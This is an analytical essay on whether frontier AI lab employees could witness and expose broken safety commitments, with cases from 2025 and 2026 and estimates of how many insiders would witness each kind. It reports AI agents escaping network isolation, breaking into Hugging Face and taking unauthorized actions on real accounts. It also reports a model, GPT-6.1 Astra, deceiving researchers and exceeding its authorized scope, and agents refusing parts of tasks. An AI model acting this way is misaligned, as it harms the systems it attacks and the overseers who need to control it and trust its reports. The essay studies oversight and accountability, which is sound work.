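The card was six pages long and left out the results that critics most wanted, such as those from attempts to get bioweapon instructions out of the model. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google said that the model was still a "preview" and that it would publish a detailed technical report once for each family of models, after making the family generally available. A longer report followed in late June.

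The dispute therefore depends on what counts as a release and whether a late report is a broken promise. The wording Nolan and Kahn quoted contains no deadline. But Google was offering the preview to the public and promoting it to American college students. A safety report is most useful while people are deciding whether to rely on a model, so calling the model a "preview" seems a poor reason to delay the report.

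Sixty British lawmakers took the same view that August, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments and asked it to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they also complained that Google would not confirm whether government agencies had taken part in the testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It also said that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, check its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Fortune had asked Google that question in April and got no answer.

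Outsiders could see that the card was missing, but an insider could have helped explain why. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, and perhaps not even by the time the card came out. He also thought Google might have finished the tests but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the full launch. Under the first explanation, Google had released a model without yet knowing its dangers, while under the second it was only being secretive. Google's testing team knew which was true, but the public had only the spokesperson's statement that the evaluations came before the release, which gave no dates or list of tests.

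OpenAI did the same as Google. It had published the system card for Deep Research weeks after launching it, and in April 2025 it said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because that was "not a frontier model". As with danger thresholds, the company decided for itself whether its promise applied.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in 2026 that OpenAI had breached its own Preparedness Framework by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, later described what appears to be the same release in a letter that he and 28 colleagues in Congress sent to Altman on August 10, though they did not name the model.

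By their account, OpenAI released a model in February 2026 that it had classified as a high risk for cybersecurity. The company's framework called for certain safeguards against misalignment, in case the model acted against its developers' wishes. OpenAI did not put them in place, arguing that the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human direction. That same month, the company acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this ability, although it had promised nearly a year earlier to develop ways to measure it.

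OpenAI skipped the safeguards because, it said, the model lacked an ability that it later conceded it could not measure well. That makes its defense awkward, though it could still be correct. Engineers who work with a model every day can learn a lot about where it fails, and they would have noticed without a formal test if it kept losing track of long tasks. In that case, however, the decision rested on their impressions, which outsiders cannot examine.

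The events of that summer don't settle the question either. The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI's models now clearly showed such autonomy, which was hard to deny by August, but they were describing later and more capable models. A model from February may well have lacked the autonomy its successors had by July.

The Midas Project made this case without a leak, by comparing OpenAI's public framework with its published cybersecurity rating and its public admission about the tests. Steven Adler had used the same method in 2025 to question OpenAI's fine-tuning tests. The method works only when a company publishes enough for outsiders to find a contradiction. If OpenAI had said nothing about its missing autonomy tests, the Midas Project would have had a weaker case. An employee could have strengthened the case by revealing whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group had objected, or whether staff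 had privately judged the model to be more autonomous than the company said.

### Hugging Face and the German website

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had reached its production systems and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent. The public did not know who was responsible until five days later, when OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own.

OpenAI had received signs of trouble much earlier. Casar (2026) wrote to Altman again on September 2, after reading the company's technical report and METR's separate investigation, which had covered only part of the period. The events he picked out from them can be set beside what outside researchers later suggested about a website in Germany:

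| Date in 2026 | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | OpenAI's agents first got past the barrier between its systems and the internet | August |
| By June | OpenAI found that agents were using a German website and cut off their access, according to outside researchers | By September 9 |
| June 27 and July 5 | OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity, and the evaluations continued | August |
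| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The same day |
| July 21 | OpenAI took responsibility | The same day |

An alert from a security system does not prove that any employee understood what was happening. In their August letter, Casar and his colleagues wrote that the intrusion seemed to have begun days before OpenAI became aware of it. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and nobody at OpenAI could have warned the public during those days because nobody there knew of it.

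Time magazine quoted an unnamed OpenAI staffer as saying that the affair felt from outside like "a big warning shot", but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Senator Richard Blumenthal repeated the remark in a September 9 letter to Altman and asked for a list of every such incident (Blumenthal (2026)).

OpenAI confirmed a little of this in a footnote to its August 31 reply to Congress, which mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". Casar complained that the company did not describe or count them. The staffer's remark is vague as well. "Related incidents" could mean attacks on other companies, or models briefly reaching a part of the network that they should not have. The staffer gave no dates, and spoke only after Hugging Face had made the subject public. Even so, outsiders could hardly have learned of related incidents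 by studying one break-in, and the remark gave Congress a specific question to ask.

By the time Blumenthal wrote, outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June and had taken steps to stop it. If so, the staff who cut off the agents' access already knew about the website when the company took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack in July and when it published its technical report in late August. Blumenthal treated the website as evidence that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. He asked when the company had learned that its agents were using other sites, why it had not disclosed this, and when it had told the board committee that oversees safety. An employee with access to the internal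 records could answer these questions, while the researchers could only infer the answers.

It is less clear which commitment, if any, OpenAI broke. No company had needed to promise that its models would not break into other firms, because everyone already expected them not to. The relevant written promises are in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In August the lawmakers asked how OpenAI had classified the models involved, who had decided this and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the evaluation began. According to Casar, OpenAI had answered none of these questions by September 2. It had also neither confirmed nor denied a Reuters report about earlier tests with disconnected monitoring systems. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the largest AI safety incident to date involved a broken safety commitment.

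Authorized testers of OpenAI's models also found problems. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute revealed that during the institute's cybersecurity tests, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, had taken two unauthorized actions involving real accounts and services. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for OpenAI, identified another incident, in which models reached the internet after being told they had no access to it. These testers could see what the models did in their own exercises, but not how often the same thing had happened inside OpenAI.

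### The cases side by side

| Case | Promise or expectation | Who revealed it | Delay | Company's reply | Did staff already know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment compute (OpenAI) | 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, over four years | About six anonymous sources, through Fortune | Ten months after the pledge | None to Fortune | Yes, both the team and the executives |
| India test (Microsoft and OpenAI) | Review by the joint safety board before a first release | Kokotajlo, repeating what others had told him | At least 17 months | Microsoft denied in June 2024 that the test used an OpenAI model | Yes, if his account is right |
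| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | A public safety report on each major release | Journalists and policy experts | Almost none | It had kept its commitments, and a fuller report would follow | Yes, but anyone could see it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Safeguards against misalignment | The Midas Project | Short, since the key facts were public in the month of release | The model lacked long-range autonomy | They knew of the decision, but nobody has said whether they disputed it |
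| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | That models under test would not attack other companies | Hugging Face | 11 days after OpenAI's second internal alert | It took responsibility five days later | Of earlier incidents, yes. Of the attack itself, apparently not at first |
| German website (OpenAI) | That OpenAI would disclose related incidents | Independent researchers | More than two months, if OpenAI knew by June | Blumenthal asked for an explanation by September 24 | The researchers think so |

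Murati's testimony is not in the table because it does not establish that a model actually skipped its review.

The table shows that insiders can reveal things that outsiders have no practical way to find. Without Kahn's sources, the public might still believe that OpenAI had given a fifth of its compute to the Superalignment team. Outsiders were faster, but they had easier cases, such as the missing model card. It is fairer to compare cases that a company could have kept secret, and in those the outsiders were often lucky. Hugging Face found the intruder because it was the victim. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's network, no other company would have had anything to discover.

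The cases from the summer of 2026 also offer a rough test of whether insiders warn the public. Outsiders found the break-in and the website on their own. As far as anyone outside knows, no employee had already told the public about the earlier trouble, although the Time quotation suggests that staff were aware of related incidents. That is discouraging, but it covers only one company over a few weeks. Kahn's sources took ten months to speak, so somebody at OpenAI might have come forward by the following spring. An employee might also have told a regulator in confidence, without the public hearing about it.

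Five of the six cases involve OpenAI. This could be because OpenAI breaks more promises than its rivals, but it could equally be because its former employees are more willing to talk, reporters cover it more, or it publishes more for critics to compare. The table can't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic's absence from the list is therefore only weak evidence in its favor, and the table provides no evidence about companies whose staff never speak to reporters and whose documents promise little.

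The delays are also misleading because they cover only breaches that have already been exposed. A breach from 2024 that comes to light in 2030, for example, is not yet included. The true average delay is almost certainly longer, and some breaches will never come to light.

Because those cases are missing, nobody can use the table to calculate a detection probability either, meaning the chance that at least one insider makes a broken commitment known outside the company. That would require the total number of breaches, including hidden ones. Casar and his colleagues requested roughly this kind of figure when they asked OpenAI how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. Casar wrote that OpenAI had not answered by September 2.

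## Which employees would see a promise being broken?

To expose a broken commitment, an employee must be a witness, someone who knows what the company did, what it had promised, and that the two conflict. Thousands of people may use a company's newest model at work, but far fewer would notice if the company broke a promise about it. For some promises, fewer than ten might.

Published figures are scarce, so any count of witnesses is an estimate. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow AI development. The companies' combined staff must therefore be considerably larger. The teams that handle safety commitments are small by comparison. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, had shrunk to about 25 people by the end.

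| Promise | What would show a breach | Who knows it | Witnesses (estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | A promised test never ran, ran too late, or ran only on another version | Evaluators, their managers, the panel that reviews the results | 20 to 40 per model, of whom 5 to 10 know about every test |
| Limits on internal deployment | Staff used a model without a required approval or safeguard | The people who grant access, run the monitoring and set the rules | 10 to 50, among thousands of users |
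| Pausing at a danger threshold | Leaders concluded that a model had crossed the threshold and carried on | Senior evaluators, safety leaders, top executives | 5 to 20 |
| Pausing after an alarm | Nobody resolved the alarm, and work continued | Staff on call in the safety, security and research teams | 6 to 15 per alarm |

Any of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, but the overall finding that there are many users and few witnesses is more reliable.

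### Testing before release

Evaluators, the people who run the tests, know when they started and finished, which version of the model they had and how thoroughly they tested it. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web in August 2026 that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement. If five to ten people run the tests in each of these areas, OpenAI has 15 to 30 evaluators for a given model. Their managers and the Safety Advisory Group might bring the total to between 20 and 40.

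Most of these people know only their own part of the work. Someone who tests for biological risks may not know whether the cybersecurity tests finished on time. Evaluators know which version they tested, and the engineers who prepare a model for release know which version the public got, so showing that a company tested only an earlier version requires both facts. Perhaps five to ten people see enough of the whole schedule to do this without asking colleagues.

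A few reviewers could also see a promise being broken. Anthropic (2025) asked its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and the outside evaluator METR to review a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The report covered evidence up to August 20, but Anthropic finished it on October 26, so readers could not have learned much from it about what the company did between those dates.

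Sometimes the evidence exists but nobody has looked at it. Anthropic's models were able to hack real systems during tests because a third party hosting the tests had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company started looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own, and that it had generally reviewed just a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact until then. Even an employee who was free to speak could not have warned anyone about an incident in a transcript nobody had read.

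### Limits on internal deployment

Staff often use a new model for weeks before the public hears about it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before it was announced. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to the company's latest risk report, as summarized in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

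All these users could help show whether a company had kept a simple promise. If it had pledged that nobody would use a model in-house before a certain date, anyone with access could say when they first used it. But the companies mostly promise to monitor internal use or to put safeguards around it, and a user can rarely tell whether the monitoring or safeguards are working. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran its unreleased model Astra with tools, but an engineer who asks Astra to fix a program gets the same answer whether or not the monitor is on.

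In its risk report, Anthropic disclosed one instance in which its models had run without the required safeguards against biological risks, though it found no evidence of misuse. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. If this is the same lapse, as seems likely, the safeguard was missing for most of a year while Anthropic's staff used its models every day. Employees who never ask about pathogens would not notice that a filter for such questions is missing.

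An employee can break a rule without knowing it. Anthropic wrote in August that it was building controls to stop its staff from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations" than its new standards required. People who run agents also do not always watch them closely. In another case from the risk report, Claude agents refused to do parts of a task, and their human operators found out only through a manual review three days later.

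The employees who would see a promise being broken are those who decide who gets access, maintain the monitoring systems and write the rules. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR obtained non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they used and monitored AI internally. The employees who compiled this information probably had to gather facts from several teams, and may have ended up understanding their company's internal deployment better than almost any of their colleagues. A reasonable estimate is that 10 to 50 people per company know both what the rules require and whether the company follows them.

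Anthropic seems to expect that its staff will often be unsure whether they have seen a breach. In March 2026 it announced a revised policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which lets employees make "informal inquiries about potential RSP violations". This could enable a puzzled user to act as a witness, because someone who knows the rules can tell the user whether what they saw was allowed. But the company would hear of the problem before anyone outside did, and it would also provide the answer.

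### Pause triggers

A pause trigger works only if someone decides that its condition has been met. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and "expert assessments". It did not say who had decided. If the decision followed OpenAI's framework, going from the Safety Advisory Group to the company's leaders with oversight from a board committee, perhaps five to 20 people took part.

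Suppose they had decided the opposite and kept working as before. An evaluator outside the group could have told the public that the scores looked alarming, but not that the leaders believed Astra was at the Critical level and continued anyway. Only people involved in the decision would know that, and the leaders among them would be reporting their own conduct. A member of the Safety Advisory Group who saw the leaders reject its advice would have seen only something the framework allows.

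More people can see a trigger that depends on an alarm. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams. If each team has two to five people on call, six to 15 people would learn of an alarm at the same moment, and they could later say how long it went unresolved. According to OpenAI, staff must then carry out the pause themselves, although Nolan (2026) described it as automatic in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Staff could therefore fail to pause, and their colleagues would probably notice.

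Even here, the witnesses might disagree about what they saw. The teams may carry on if they can "conclusively determine" that the alarm is false, but evidence that seems conclusive to one engineer may not convince another. Anthropic had a similar problem when its automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks and human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, which kept those tasks in use longer than they should have been. A colleague watching a reviewer do this would have seen an ordinary judgment call that only later turned out to be wrong.

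### Wording that leaves a witness unsure

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". An evaluator may know that a model broke into four systems, but the company can still argue about whether four is "many" and whether the systems were properly "hardened". In August OpenAI chose caution and acted because it could not rule the level out. But its framework refers to a model that "reaches" the threshold, so a company that waited for clearer proof could have argued that it was keeping its word.

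Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is more detailed and even harder for an individual to judge. The company considers it met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective each year. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of gains into one, making training 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

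No engineer can tell from their own work whether the company has passed the threshold. Someone who now works three times as fast might think it clearly had, but the policy measures the progress of AI as a whole, and doubling researchers' productivity does not count by itself. Anthropic made this clear only on April 2, 2026, after readers had pointed out that the February wording could mean either. An employee who reported a breach in March because their work had sped up would have had a defensible reading of the policy, but the same report a month later would have been wrong.

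The company said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident about this than before. Its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer detected improvements in the models. So even the people with the best access to the evidence were unsure whether their models had crossed the threshold.

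A small revision to a commitment can change whether an employee's knowledge shows that the company has broken it. Anthropic applies its ASL-3 security standard to models above certain danger thresholds. Until May 2025, the only thieves the standard was not meant to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. After the change, a security engineer who knew that a skilled colleague could steal a model could no longer conclude from this that the company's protections fell short of the standard.

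The February 2026 revision was much larger and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now sets out many of its plans in a "roadmap" and describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic says it will grade itself openly, and an employee can still report a missed goal, but that would not be a report of a broken promise. Employees also have to keep up with changes to the policy, because the company issued five versions between late February and early July 2026.

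Some commitments depend on what rivals do. Anthropic will follow certain stricter recommendations only where it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". OpenAI's exception allows it to release a risky model once a competitor has released a similar one. An OpenAI evaluator who knew everything about the tests and saw the company release such a model without the usual safeguards would still have to find out whether the leaders had used this exception and whether the competitor's model was similar. Judging the similarity may require information that only the competitor has.

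Vague wording and exceptions are useful because a company that binds itself to an exact number, for example, may end up following a bad test. But each exception turns a fact that an employee could have reported into something to argue about. Anthropic admits a related problem in its policy, where it says that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate.

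### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and one of whether it reported its actions.

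The people who ran those two evaluations, perhaps 10 to 20 if each had a small team, could confirm the scores. Staff who had tried the model in their own work could add examples. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays the Journal's report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, so at least some researchers must have seen this or read about it in the test records.

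Confirming that the scores were the reason is harder. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it may have had commercial reasons to skip another launch in October. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to look careful after the Hugging Face attack. No evidence has emerged that either consideration mattered, and Jain's explanation is plausible, partly because few companies would choose to call their own product deceptive. Still, an evaluator who saw terrible scores would know only that OpenAI had a good reason to cancel. The people in the discussion, perhaps five to ten of them, know whether it was the actual reason.

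It is also unclear which written commitment, if any, set "the bar". The Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns what a model can do, while these two tests measured how it behaved. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra with the same scores, an evaluator could usefully have told the public that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, but might have found no published threshold that the company had violated.

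### Whether training stopped in the summer of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had paused some training after their models attacked real computer systems. OpenAI described several partial pauses. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it halted frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could safely resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller training runs continued. So an employee could truthfully have said that OpenAI was training models throughout August without contradicting the company.

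Ten days after that statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, as it later told reporters. This didn't necessarily break its promise, because OpenAI had said only that a reinforcement learning run was on hold, and developers normally train a model to predict text before turning to reinforcement learning. An employee who knew about the new model but not the exact terms of the pause might well have thought the promise was broken, and could have raised a false alarm in good faith.

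The extent of Anthropic's pause was less clear. For "several weeks", the company stopped training unreleased models in "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks in which a model practices and earns rewards. By August 31, most of this training had resumed, while some environments were waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic did not say how many environments it had paused or on which days. The commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* described this as the pause that mattered, since the company's halt to cybersecurity tests was relatively minor, but said the training pause looked smaller than OpenAI's.

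Many employees could confirm part of it. The staff responsible for an environment would probably notice if the company switched it off. They were used to interruptions, because in April Anthropic had frozen all changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them, and asked their owners to test and repair them. If dozens of people own environments, each could say whether their own had stopped in August. To confirm that all the higher-risk ones had stopped, someone would need the full list and the records of what ran on the company's chips. Perhaps 10 to 30 people at each company, mainly those who run the training systems, could check this.

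The claim would be easier to refute than to confirm. A single engineer whose environment was on the list but kept running could show that the pause was incomplete. But the engineer would have to know that the environment was on the list, and Anthropic itself chose which environments to label "higher-risk".

If one of these announcements had been false, the company would have misled the public, but it would not necessarily have missed a pause trigger. Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had earlier argued it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards. It paused anyway, telling them it had wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which its models run. Adler, who now helps run a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune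 that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad-hoc decisions to slow down". This matters for witnesses, because staff know what to look for if a company says beforehand what will make it stop and for how long. When it announces a pause afterwards, they have to reconstruct what was running weeks earlier.

Anthropic's next delay will be even harder to confirm. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by "at least six weeks, from November to January", according to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said the company wanted the time mainly to improve security and alignment. The training had not begun, so nothing had to stop. Employees can see that no such run took place in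 December, but only those who knew the original schedule can confirm that one was planned. And if the chips or the data would not have been ready until January anyway, only people who knew that could say that the decision to delay changed nothing.

### When a company breaks up a safety team

Members of a team that handles one safety commitment from beginning to end make good witnesses, because they see the promise, the work and the result. OpenAI has reportedly broken up three such teams: Superalignment, then AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very advanced AI, and, in July 2026, Preparedness. OpenAI denies disbanding Preparedness but does not dispute that separate leaders, who all report to Jain, now handle different risks.

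The Next Web concluded that "no single team now holds the whole picture". If so, roughly as many people may know about any one kind of test as before, but fewer can say whether OpenAI ran every test it had promised for a given model. Jain and the members of the Safety Advisory Group presumably can, but they are senior people who share responsibility for the result. Under the old arrangement, a fairly junior member of Preparedness might have known just as much.

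There is a good argument for OpenAI's reorganization. A central safety team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, and evaluators who sit with the engineers may learn sooner how a model behaves. They might also see things that a separate team would miss, such as a change made to the model after its tests. In that case, more OpenAI employees would know an awkward fact, though fewer of them might know which promise it contradicts.

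Breaking up a team can also lead people to speak, as it seems to have done with Superalignment. The 2026 change may lead fewer people to speak, because according to The Next Web nobody appears to have lost a job over it. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, stayed at OpenAI to study AI that improves itself, but Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, left in July. Heidecke presumably knows a great deal about how OpenAI tested its models up to then, including o3, but less about models it has trained since.

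## How does secrecy inside a company reduce the number of witnesses?

When a company breaks up a safety team, it scatters knowledge that one group used to hold. Compartmentalization does this deliberately, by letting each employee see only the information the job requires. Companies usually do it to prevent theft, but the same barriers can keep employees from noticing a broken promise.

### Access lists, code names and separate networks

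A company that wants to keep a project secret internally usually starts with an access list. Managers name the people who may open the project's files, chat channels and models, and the company's systems block everyone else. The project gets a code name, so a colleague who sees it on a calendar learns little. A need-to-know rule forbids people on the list from discussing the work with anyone who isn't. The company can also move the most sensitive work to a separate network, or to machines with no internet connection, which an ordinary work laptop cannot reach.

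The access list keeps some employees from reading test results they would otherwise have read. The need-to-know rule may prevent even more people from becoming witnesses, because employees learn much of what they know about other teams from conversation.

The best-known case is OpenAI's work on o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted a system of "tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) explains that only employees "read into" a project could see its code and data. According to The Decoder, members of the o1 project, code-named Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the barriers separated even senior staff from one another. OpenAI also installed fingerprint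 scanners at sensitive labs and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection.

One person told the Financial Times that at OpenAI "you either had everything or nothing", but that the company later began giving more people access to the parts they needed. That made work easier but didn't necessarily create more witnesses. Someone with access to one part of a project may know only the test results or only the launch plan, and so couldn't compare the two as someone who had "everything" could.

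The public does not know how many people had access to the o1 project, or what share of them worked on safety. Steven Adler doubted that OpenAI had run the fine-tuned tests it had promised for some of its models, including o1. If the company skipped them for o1, most of its staff lacked the access needed to notice.

### Evidence from 2026

OpenAI tightened access again in August 2026, this time because it found that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It allowed staff to run the model only in higher-security research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power devoted to Astra-class models in the training work it analyzed fell by 59.2% in the following week, while other models used most of the computing power this freed. The company did not say how many people lost access, but fewer researchers were probably working with Astra when it most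 needed watching.

Anthropic has published more about its rules than about how it applies them. In October 2024 it described plans for several clearance levels, role-specific permissions, and "multi-tier compartmentalization" of its most valuable information. Employees would get only temporary access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and would need a colleague's approval first. The company called the plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place. Its July 2026 policy mentions "regular-clearance" staff, which implies others have a higher clearance.

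A government order can also reduce the number of witnesses by cutting off employees' access to a model for reasons unrelated to their jobs. Kahn (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic on June 12, 2026, from giving foreign nationals access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company disabled both for all customers that night. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, Anthropic said that the ban extended to its own foreign employees.

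The evidence about Google DeepMind mostly concerns secrecy toward outsiders. Fortune (2026) noted that the company introduced a tougher internal review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Employees can still know what is in an embargoed paper, but outsiders have less to compare with the company's promises.

Short access lists also make it easier to identify a source. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report that OpenAI's security team gives news stories about the company to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and staff messages. The tool finds the files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, but such a list would narrow the search much more if six people had access to a file than if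 2,000 did.

Employees' worries about unreleased models can still get past these barriers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. But compartmentalization mainly hides details such as dates, versions and approvals, and an employee can fear a model without knowing them.

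Secrets also get out by accident. Fortune (2026) reported that the public learned of an unreleased Anthropic model in March 2026 because the company had left material about it in an unsecured data store. AI coding tools make such mistakes easier to find because they can search for exposed files automatically. That could help outsiders a little, but a company is unlikely to accidentally expose the particular document that proves it broke a safety commitment.

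### What the companies are protecting

The companies have good reasons for secrecy. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without having paid to train it, and can remove its safeguards. Research secrets are valuable too, because a rival can use them to build a similar model. In early 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it, but didn't reach the systems that held the models, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*. A forum where any employee can read about other teams' work is very useful to both potential witnesses and thieves.

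Employees can also carry secrets to competitors. Fortune reported in August 2026 that, according to the research group Zeki, a quarter of the people who had left Google DeepMind in the past year joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI.

Some of the stated reasons for secrecy are weaker. OpenAI sped up its 2025 clampdown after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation requires only those answers, which any customer can get, so limiting what each employee knew about o1 would not have prevented it, although it could protect the methods OpenAI used to build the model.

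Since then companies have gained another reason to compartmentalize, because their own AI agents can act like disloyal insiders. OpenAI shut down part of its training system on July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Anthropic recommends compartmentalization for the whole industry, partly to limit what a misaligned model could sabotage. Anthropic also wants controls strong enough to restrain employees "up to and including the company's CEO" once AI can automate research. Such controls may prevent some broken promises, such as an executive secretly using a model without its safeguards. So people who want companies to be safe can't simply ask them to abolish compartmentalization.

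The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

### Sharing safety facts without technical secrets

Much of the information that would reveal a broken commitment is of little use to a spy, who would gain almost nothing from learning that biology tests ended on March 9, that they covered the final version of the model, or that a committee approved the release. A company could show these facts to every employee while still restricting access to its weights and training methods.

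Test contents are harder to share, because a detailed record of how a model helped design a pathogen is itself dangerous. Evidence about whether a company keeps its security promises is even harder to share, because telling thousands of employees the details of any shortfalls in its defenses would help any thief among them.

Anthropic attempts a separation of this kind in its current policy. Its risk reports set out the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. The company promises to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all regular-clearance staff. According to the policy, employees who have read the full report can object if the public version leaves out something that outsiders need to judge the risk. The contents page of one Anthropic risk report, for instance, lists a section on the security of model weights and an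 appendix that the company has redacted entirely.

Two hundred readers is far more than the perhaps five to 20 people who would witness a decision about a danger threshold. They can tell whether the public version of the report matches the internal one, though most can't tell whether the internal one is true. Wide circulation still helps, because it makes the report more likely to reach someone who would recognize a false statement, such as an evaluator reading about her own tests. The company would have to risk her noticing or leave the subject out. But the reports come only every three to six months, so a short breach could be over before anyone reads about it.

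Sharing information with employees also doesn't guarantee that any of them will pass it on. OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 hack that April but did not tell the public, who learned of it only when the New York Times reported it.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, suggests that thousands of people can work on a secret without it coming out. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used an official personnel history to show that employment peaked at 125,310. Turnover was so high that he estimates about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945.

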